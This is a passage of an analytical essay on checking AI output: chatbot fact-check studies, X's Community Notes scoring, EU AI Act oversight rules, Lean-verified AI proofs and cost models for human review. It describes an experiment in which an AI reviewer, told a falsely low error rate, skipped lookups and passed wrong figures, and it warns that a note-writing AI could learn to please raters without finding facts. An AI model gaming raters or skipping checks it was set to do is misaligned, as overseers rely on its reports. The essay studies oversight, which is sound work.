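Six of the seven later errors were repeats. Two Gemini models, for instance, kept describing an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. The seventh was a new error by Grok, which dropped an invented remark it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, after the fact-check but then denied that he was the mayor.

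Some of the improvement clearly came from the fact-checks, because the chatbots cited them. It is harder to tell how much, because other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that it left alone. Chatbots' answers also vary from day to day, so some wrong answers would have become correct by chance. But chance should also have produced about as many new errors, and the list contains only one. If Full Fact repeated every question to every model, chance can't explain most of the fall in errors.

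The list doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact hasn't said how many claims it tested. It is also better evidence about pictures than about statements in general, since 27 of the 33 entries from before publication concern a photograph or a video. In one, Grok said a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station was from Tel Aviv. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The objection is reasonable, because a model that can't open the image has to guess from the words around it.

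Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact-checks were already online. The result fits the idea that chatbots do well once somebody has published the answer, but it doesn't show how the website would have done before then.

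Full Fact concludes that chatbots can't replace fact-checkers. Its test supports the narrower claim that chatbots do much better when they can draw on a fact-checker's work. Once a reporter has traced the Glasgow video, any number of chatbots can reuse the result. Reviewing each chatbot's answer by hand would take far more work.

### Answers that expire

A correct fact-check may become wrong later. In JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese test by Niwa and colleagues, the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. One such question is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. A label of "right" or "wrong" therefore needs a date, and someone or something has to recheck it.

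The test has 1,913 claims, taken from AI answers to 85 questions. The three annotators worked from up to ten web pages per claim, all from an approved list that included ministries, newspapers and listed companies. Niwa and colleagues left two fact-checking sites off the list so that nobody could copy a verdict. The annotators cost about $7.50 a claim.

For 29% of the claims, the annotators found too little evidence to decide. The searches had nearly always returned some pages, and one annotator's verdict overrode another's "not enough information", so nobody who judged these claims had reached a verdict. Some would have been easy to settle with the excluded sites or with PDF documents, which the search skipped. Others may concern facts that nobody has published. A better AI model reading the same pages could only guess at the answers too.

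The six AI models did worse on direct answers than on side details, but the size of the gap varied. Given the page with the evidence, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the side details, while GPT-5.1 was right on 71% and 75%. The gap was statistically clear for only three of the six models. Side details outnumbered direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so a detector's average score can look good even when it does worst on the claim the user asked about.

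The models did much better when they were given evidence. GPT-5.1's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the three possible labels, was 0.55 when it had only the claim and 0.77 when it also had the passage that the annotators had relied on. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar pattern, in which models working from memory did poorly and reasoning added only 0.06. Good evidence helped more than reasoning or web search.

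The smaller models' labels also depended on the text shown with a claim. LLM-jp-4, one of these models, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw each claim with the deciding passage, and 93% when it also saw the question and the whole AI answer, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. It seems to have treated the rest of the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

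### Notes that people on both sides find helpful

Professional fact-checkers can cover only a small share of what people post. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, spreads the work among volunteers. They write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

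A simple majority wouldn't achieve this, because one political camp could outvote the other. X's software instead tries to explain each rating with a formula:

*rating* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average over all ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is large when the two match. The software works out these viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without any labels for left or right. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the part of a note's appeal that viewpoint can't explain. In the basic version of the system, X shows a note if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4.

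Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and are all equally generous. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and the average rating is 0.3. Note A gets 90 ratings from the first camp and 10 from the second, while note B gets 50 from each.

| | First camp: helpful | Second camp: helpful | All raters: helpful | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
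| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.20 | No |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | Yes |

Note A is more popular overall only because more of its raters came from the camp that liked it. With two camps of this kind, *i*ₙ is the midpoint between their approval rates minus the overall average, so extra votes from that camp don't raise it. Unlike this example, the real software also shrinks the scores of notes with few ratings.

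In July 2025, X began letting outside developers' AI systems research and write notes too. X labels these notes, and people still do all the rating that decides whether a note is good enough to publish. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which software flags possible errors and a person investigates them.

Researchers who helped design the arrangement, including members of X's own team, warned that AI systems could submit more notes than volunteers can keep up with. If volunteers give 100,000 ratings a day, 1,000 notes would get an average of 100 each, but 10,000 notes would get only 10 each, and good notes would wait longer for a decision. On a breaking story, a day's delay may mean that most readers see the post without the note. X could reduce the problem by limiting how many notes each AI system may submit, with higher limits for those with a good record.

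The other problem is that a well-written false note can persuade raters in both camps. The formula measures agreement, and agreement between opponents is good evidence that a note isn't partisan but weaker evidence that it's true. If a false note fools three-quarters of the raters in each camp, it gets the same score as note B. Raters who disagree about politics may still make the same mistake if they don't open the link. An AI system that learns from past ratings might also get better at pleasing raters without getting better at finding facts.

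People also write persuasive false notes, but the objection is more serious for AI because one system can write thousands of notes in the same convincing style. X could measure the risk by having professionals check a random sample of the notes it has shown, or by planting notes with known errors among those awaiting ratings and removing them before publication.

### Whether reporting can outlast checking

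If a chatbot's errors about the news come mostly from missing or outdated evidence, people may do more good by reporting the news than by reviewing the chatbot's answers. They would still find out what happened, and software would compare each AI answer with their published reports.

The Full Fact and NPR results give this view some support. Software also has an advantage in finding reports that few people would read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it for him.

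Some facts about events can be checked without a reporter. Seismometers record an earthquake's strength, and election offices publish counts that software can read directly. AI systems can also do part of a reporter's job, such as comparing a video with satellite images to work out where someone filmed it. But no instrument records what a minister said in a private meeting, and a witness may talk only to someone she trusts. The need for human reporting will probably shrink unevenly, and last longest where the evidence is in people's memories or in documents that somebody wants to hide.

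Reporters also check claims, for example by calling a second hospital when the first one's figures look wrong. If they don't, software that treats their articles as correct will pass the errors on to everyone who asks. People may not be needed for much longer to compare AI answers with published reports, but they are still needed to check those reports against what happened, at least for events that leave no automatic record.

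AI-generated fakes now make up nearly a quarter of what the charity Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026), so in this respect the work of checking news claims is growing. Paying for that work may become harder. The EBU and BBC cite the *Financial Times*, which said its search traffic had fallen by 25% to 30%, and they suspect that AI answers are drawing readers away from publishers. If chatbots take away the income that newsrooms use to pay reporters, both the chatbots and the software that checks them will have fewer reliable sources to search.

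## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Publishers in the EU now have a legal reason to check AI-written news. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required them to label some AI-written text unless a person has reviewed it. The Act also requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, but those rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Most chatbots and writing tools are not high-risk, and the Act contains no general duty to check whether their output is true.

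### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it affects a product's safety or because it is used in one of eight areas. These include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Within these areas, whether a system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than its technology. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The same language model could run both, but only the second system would be high-risk. The administration of justice is another of the eight areas, so a tool that helps a judge research the law can be high-risk. A tool that helps a lawyer draft a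 brief generally isn't, though the lawyer's own duties to the court cover the brief.

A company may conclude that a system in one of these areas isn't high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, but it must document that assessment. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, according to draft guidelines covered in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

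The makers of ordinary chatbots have lighter duties. They must make sure people know they are talking to a machine and mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, but neither duty requires the output to be accurate.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the closest thing to a general duty and applies to any organisation whose staff use AI at work. It used to require a sufficient level of literacy. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, softened this requirement. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

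### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

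- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a "stop" button

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check each result, so an overseer could have all five abilities and still not read most of the output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds little protection if both misread the same blurred photographs. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

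Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives their duties in full.

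Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to IAPP, but a chart doesn't show how well overseers do their job.

The wording on automation bias is also weak, since it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much, because training in AI doesn't seem to protect doctors from its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer must check each day.

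### What counts as reviewing a published text

Article 50(4) covers AI-written text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples such as an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, or a weather institute's AI-written storm warning. The article does not cover fantasy novels. It also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, because nobody has published it. The AI answers that the BBC and EBU tested, about a fifth of which were materially wrong, would therefore need neither this label nor a review.

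A publisher can leave out the label if it meets two conditions. First, a person must have reviewed the text, or an editor must have exercised real control over it. Second, a person or company must hold editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Readers should be able to find out easily who holds it.

The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. The review must include fact-checking. Spell-checking, cursory approval and automated review don't count. In one example that fails, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-written articles before a human editor checks the grammar. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exception.

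The guidelines don't specify how thorough the fact-checking must be. Suppose an article on diet and disease contains 40 checkable claims. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours at 25 minutes per claim, the time DeepFact's specialists spent on research reports. A newspaper might manage two minutes per claim, or 80 minutes in total, but the editor would probably miss more errors.

A sensible minimum would be for the editor to check every claim that could seriously mislead a reader against a source other than the AI text, and to record that source. The record would help the publisher show that the review took place. The editor could presumably use a detector to find likely errors, as long as she also examined the substance herself.

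Article 50(4) lets publishers skip human review if they label the text as AI-generated. But the label may reduce readers' trust. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not the text was true. Publishers therefore have a reason to review their AI-written text, but also to exaggerate how carefully they have done so. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

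The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, so a publisher that follows them could still be wrong about what the Act requires.

### When the rules apply

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

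| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems in the eight areas | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems that affect product safety | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 either way. A company could release a recruitment system in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting Article 14, as long as its design didn't change significantly. The exemption may not last long, because AI companies update their products often, though not every update will count as a significant change.

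The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on several articles, including 14 and 26. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026) said that guidance on the requirements and on deployers' duties would follow. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already written a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

### The case against relying on an overseer

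Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight rules like these rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which they do poorly. Officials miss many of its errors and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Green also argued that promising human oversight does harm, because it helps government agencies legitimise flawed algorithms that the public might otherwise have rejected.

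The evidence on people's ability to oversee AI is more mixed than Green's argument implies. In Biro's simulation, most of the doctors missed each planted error in the drafts they had to approve. DeepFact's specialists, who judged each claim before seeing the agent's evidence, ended up more accurate than the agent. Both set-ups could arguably satisfy Article 14 because a person could override the AI, even though the oversight worked well only in DeepFact.

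The promise of human oversight makes things worse if lawmakers would otherwise have refused to allow the algorithm. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, even weak oversight is a small improvement.

Even good reviewers can run out of time. Naito points out that they can review outputs properly only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review each one and *C* is the reviewers' total time. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers once delays the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3).

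More accurate AI wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% while output grows from 10,000 documents to 30,000, errors rise from 200 to 300. Axios adds that people might stop checking altogether if AI is right often enough. Naito's model is theoretical, though, and covers fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and court filings. A hospital that controls its caseload might keep up.

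Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the person in the loop may become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest person similarly takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

A caseworker who has to review 200 AI-assessed benefit claims in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If she approves a wrongful refusal, her name is on the decision, even though her employer set the quota and another company built the system.

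The Act gives her some protection because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer, and under the Commission's guidelines an employee who follows instructions is not a separate deployer. Her employer must also give her the support she needs, and two minutes per claim is arguably not enough. But Articles 14 and 26 do not stop her employer from blaming her afterwards.

### Accuracy and accountability

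One reason to have a person oversee an AI system is accuracy, because the person may catch the system's errors. The other is accountability, because someone has to explain a bad decision, correct it and answer for the harm. A defender of human oversight can accept much of what Green says about accuracy and still think accountability requires a person.

People affected by a decision need someone who can change it. A man whose benefit claim was refused may know that the agency used an outdated income figure. Handling his appeal is easier than spotting the error among 200 claims, because he brings the evidence. Article 26 requires deployers in the eight areas to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some of those decisions. But appeals don't reveal every error. A job applicant the software ranked fortieth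 may never find out what it got wrong, and someone who receives too much money has little reason to complain.

An official can use the power to stop a system without catching every error. If an update doubles the number of wrongful refusals, she could notice the pattern in the appeals or in a sample audit of the logs, and suspend the system. But this power is of little use if the agency has no other way to process claims and stopping the system would leave thousands of people without payments.

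Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an institution would have to justify and evaluate its AI system, and the system would need democratic review and approval.

An agency could also test its overseers before relying on them, for example by planting 100 known errors among a month's claims. If the caseworkers caught 30, their true catch rate for errors like these would probably be between 21% and 40%, and the agency would know their review was a poor safeguard. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the person in the loop needs a real job, and this test would help show whether she has one. Articles 14 and 26 don't require such a test, but the Commission could recommend it in its guidelines.

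Better detectors weaken only the accuracy reason for human oversight. Suppose software catches 99 of every 100 errors in benefit decisions, and caseworkers who read everything it passes never find the remaining one. That reading would then be a waste of time. But the person harmed by the remaining error would still need someone to hear his appeal, and the public would still need to know who had decided to use the software.

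Naito objects that when a person approves work because an unverified AI checker has passed it, they are certifying something that nobody has reviewed. This is a good argument against blind approval, but it doesn't mean that someone has to read everything. The managers of a drug company are responsible for millions of tablets they have never seen, because they are responsible for the testing. The head of an agency could be responsible for a detector in the same way, if staff regularly audited a sample of what it passed. Responsibility would then also fall on someone who can change the caseload or replace the software, unlike the caseworker in the earlier example.

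Of the two conditions in Article 50(4), human review is mainly there for accuracy and editorial responsibility for accountability. If detectors became better than editors at catching factual errors, a newspaper could stop having people review its AI-written articles without making them less accurate, but under the current guidelines it would have to start labelling them. The EU could reasonably drop the review condition then, unless it thinks readers should know that no person has checked an article, however accurate it is. It would still have good reason to keep the editorial responsibility condition.

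## What the cases share, and when a human check is worth its cost

A newspaper that wants to stop having editors review its AI-written articles should first estimate how many errors the editors catch that a detector misses, and whether catching them is worth the editors' time. Courts, clinics and government agencies can do the same calculation with their own numbers.

### What software and people each miss

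| Case | Record to check against | What software misses | What people miss | Cost of an error | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers from memory | Uncertainty detectors need none | Errors the model repeats every time | Anything they don't know and don't look up | Depends on the use | Often unclear |
| Research reports | Yes, spread over many papers | Errors whose evidence it can't find | Altered details, such as a changed number | Wrong conclusions | The report's author |
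| AI checking AI | Sometimes | Errors both systems make | Subtle errors, such as bugs in code | From a bad meal to a security flaw | Whoever deploys the systems |
| Citations | Yes, with gaps | Some real sources that don't support the claim | Invented sources that nobody looks up | Fines, and errors that others copy | The lawyer or author |
| Clinical notes and messages | Yes, but it may be wrong | Facts the draft leaves out | Omissions and plausible wrong details | Up to a patient's death | The doctor who approves the draft |
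| AI prescriptions in Utah | Partly | Drugs the patient doesn't mention | The same | From irritated skin to serious bleeding | The company and the doctor named on the prescription |
| News | Not until somebody reports the event | New events and outdated figures | Most false claims, for lack of time | A misinformed public | The publisher, if there is one |
| High-risk decisions under the EU AI Act | Usually the person's file | Mistakes in the file | Errors among hundreds of cases | A lost job or benefit | The provider and the deployer |

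Software catches errors best where the record is complete. Many of its misses come from gaps in the evidence, such as page numbers that appear only in a commercial edition, or a death toll that nobody has established yet. A better database or a phone call might fill those gaps, but a better AI model wouldn't.

People often miss errors because they don't check for them. In the dog custody dispute, either lawyer or the judge could have found out in about a minute that the two cases didn't exist. But DeepFact's specialists examined each claim and still missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

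A human reviewer adds little when she misses the same things as the software. If a patient forgets to mention a drug, neither Utah's doctors nor the AI will know about it, but a pharmacist who asks the patient again might find out.

The most harmful errors aren't always the easiest to catch. Leaving out an allergy could kill someone, but the omission is much harder to spot than an invented quotation. If an organisation judges its reviewers by how many errors they find, the reviewers may spend their time on the easy ones.

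### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, by contrast, software can check a proof completely, yet people still have work to do. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

The result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are longer sums of products that still differ only in their plus and minus signs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size, *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs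 at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number needed could be far higher than the proven minimum.

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Aaronson says Lean certifies the proofs to a standard well above what journals normally demand.

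Nobody has to read all those lines to know that the proof is valid, but someone does have to read the formal statement of the theorem to confirm that it matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, shows how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because it also allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

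Lean would reject any proof of that statement, so the slip would come to light. A slip that made the theorem easier to prove might go unnoticed, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) also gives this as the main worry about Lean, ahead of bugs in Lean itself.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who heard that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume so. In one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary.

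Reading the statement is usually much quicker than reading the proof. For a set of results that OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person checking the translation needs to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

The saving was far larger for the Riemann hypothesis, whose AI-generated proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis's formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the day after it came out. Two independent tools had confirmed that the proof established exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers had accepted it, which protects against a bug in any one of them.

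Some statements are long. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. People would have to check those definitions before anyone could rely on a proof.

No program can verify most factual claims the way Lean verifies a proof. No set of rules can establish that a patient tolerated a lower dose well. The closest equivalent is searching a court decision for a quotation, but that can't show whether the decision supports the lawyer's argument.

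The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. But mathematicians can't be fully certain of long proofs written by people either, and few of those are checked as thoroughly.

The objection about responsibility is partly right. The Lean and Mathlib communities have publicly vouched for the statement and the checking. But they haven't explained why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians value a proof largely for that explanation. Nobody needs to understand the proof, though, just to find out whether the result contains an error.

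### The price of catching one more error

For most other claims, some errors remain after the software has finished. Whether a person should look for them depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the share of passed claims that are still wrong, *h* the chance that a person catches such an error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking one claim. On average, a check prevents a loss of *q* × *h* × *L*, so it pays when

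*q* × *h* × *L* > *c*

In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the detector passed 9,330, of which 20 were wrong, so *q* is 0.214%. Suppose that *h* is 0.4, which is slightly better than the doctors did with any of the faulty messages in Biro's simulation and worse than DeepFact's specialists did on planted errors. If a check costs $7.50, the price per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, it is worth the money only if an error would cost more than about $8,700.

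| What the person checks | *q* | *h* | Loss above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, with no detector | 2% | 0.4 | $940 |
| Claims the detector flagged (90% recall) | 27% | 0.4 | $70 |
| Claims the detector passed (90% recall) | 0.214% | 0.4 | $8,700 |
| Claims the detector passed (99% recall) | 0.0215% | 0.4 | $87,000 |
| The same, with a less vigilant person | 0.0215% | 0.1 | $349,000 |

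The last column is also the average cost of catching one error. Checking all 9,330 passed claims would cost about $70,000 and catch 8 of the 20 errors. Checking the 670 flagged claims would cost about $5,000 and catch 72 errors, or more if the flags made the reviewer more careful. So a good detector makes human checking much more worthwhile for flagged claims and much less so for the rest.

The bottom two rows show how a better detector can make the human check that follows it less cost-effective. Raising recall from 90% to 99% makes each remaining error ten times as expensive to find. If the reviewer sees so few errors that her attention drops and *h* falls to 0.1, that cost rises another fourfold.

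At these prices, it isn't worth paying a person to check claims about acne cream that have already passed a check, but the harm from a missed interaction with a blood thinner could well exceed $87,000.

The result also depends on what the check costs. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. A one-minute citation lookup then costs $5, and she would almost always notice that a case didn't exist. With *h* at 0.95 and *q* still at 0.214%, the check is worth its cost if an error would cost more than about $2,500. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* that amount, not counting any damage to her client's case or her own reputation. By making checks faster, better access to sources can therefore justify human checks that would otherwise be too expensive.

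### Why sample audits come out ahead

Suppose an error costs $5,000. Checking all the passed claims would cost $70,000 and prevent about $40,000 in losses. Checking a random sample of 500 would cost $3,750 and prevent about $2,100, so it would also cost more than it saves by catching errors.

The sample is worth buying because it provides information about the rest of the output. Suppose an update to the AI system raises the error rate among passed claims from 0.214% to 2%. The next batch would contain about 167 extra errors, costing more than $800,000. If the organisation investigated whenever the auditor found three or more errors in a sample, it would have a 76% chance of noticing the change from that one sample. If nothing had changed, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1%. Both probabilities allow for the auditor missing 60% of the errors she checks.

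A sample of 500 claims is almost as informative about ten million claims as about ten thousand, so the cost of auditing per claim produced falls as output grows. The auditor also has time to check each sampled claim properly, and colleagues can plant errors in the sample to measure how many she catches.

Reviewing every draft also limits how much time AI can save. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI draft, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that a person who reviews every draft can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one without AI, even if the drafts are perfect. If someone reviewed only 5% of the drafts and accepted the rest, the limit would rise to about 41 times. GPT-5's drafts weren't good enough for that, because graders preferred them to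 the expert's own work only 39% of the time. But once drafts are good enough, the difference in speed will create strong pressure to stop reviewing all of them.

### When the reviewer trusts the AI too much

The calculation above treats a check as something with a fixed price. In practice, a reviewer also decides how long to look. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds the same proportion of whatever errors remain. Below some error rate, *q*₀, looking at all costs more than it saves:

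*q*₀ = *κ* / (*L* − *R*)

Here *κ* is the average time to find an error that is present, and *R* is the time to repair it. *L* is again the loss from a missed error, but in minutes. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, *q*₀ is about 0.85%. When the share of drafts with an error, *q*, is above *q*₀, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*₀).

The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if only 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts will still contain an error after her review. A better AI system therefore saves the reviewer time without improving the final work, until it is good enough for her to stop checking.

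In the model, a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. One who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes. So when nobody has measured the error rate, it is safer to trust the AI too little than too much.

In October 2026, Lijo tested some of these predictions in an experiment that used AI models instead of people as reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs, each containing nine financial figures from companies' quarterly filings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could look up the figures and correct them. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong.

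The reviewer saw 40 drafts, 30% of which contained a planted error. When its instructions gave the true rate, it checked every draft and no errors got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Skipping lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors added 135 minutes.

A warning didn't help much. In another version, the instructions told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

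The errors got through because the reviewer didn't look for them. Every time it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. But it had been told that the error rate was 3%, and at that rate its instructions favoured skipping the check. It followed them correctly, but the real error rate was higher. The experiment shows what happens when an organisation tells its AI reviewer that the drafts are more reliable than they are. It doesn't show that people react the same way, or explain why Biro's doctors missed so much.

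An earlier experiment, which Lijo reanalyses, offers some evidence about people. The researchers knew that GPT-4 handled a certain task badly, and they gave that task to business consultants. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have taken less care because they had little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment.

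The October experiment also includes a case where checking could stop. Before any errors were planted, Haiku's drafts were correct in all 140 briefs. By the rule used above for Utah's clean records, its true error rate was therefore probably below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check would be worth its cost. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and it corrected nothing. Dropping the review would have been safe at those stakes, but only because the 140 briefs had already been checked.

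### Where the calculation breaks down

The break-even formula counts the errors a reviewer removes but not the ones she adds. Suppose she wrongly changes one correct claim in every 1,000. At a *q* of 0.214%, she would remove about 8 errors from the 9,330 passed claims and add about 9, so the review would do more harm than good however much an error costs. With a detector at 99% recall, even one such change in 10,000 would be too many. A reviewer of very accurate output should therefore have to give evidence before changing anything, and a second person could check her changes cheaply because there would be so few.

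The formula also treats every error as a separate event, but one faulty rule about a drug interaction could cause the same mistake for hundreds of patients. Catching one of those mistakes is worth far more than *L*, because it leads to the others. If 20 errors costing $1,000 each come from one rule, the first catch could save up to $20,000, even though a single $1,000 error would never justify an $8,700 search. Losses can also be worse when they happen all at once. A hospital that can treat one extra patient with serious bleeding each week may be unable to treat fifty in one night.

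Cutting back on checking may lower *h* later, because people lose skills they don't use. This may have happened to the clinicians who became worse at finding tumours after three months with AI. Some checks may therefore be worth doing to keep reviewers in practice and available, even if the checks cost more than the errors they catch would. Utah plans to return to full review by doctors after a serious incident, which will work only if enough doctors are still there to do it.

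The person who pays for the check may not be the one who suffers the loss. If a company bears only a tenth of the cost of its errors, it will stop checking passed claims once an error's total cost falls below about $87,000, although checking is worthwhile for society down to $8,700. Fines and liability can close that gap by making the company pay more of the loss. They work best when they fall on whoever decides how much checking is done, who is usually not the doctor with two minutes per message.

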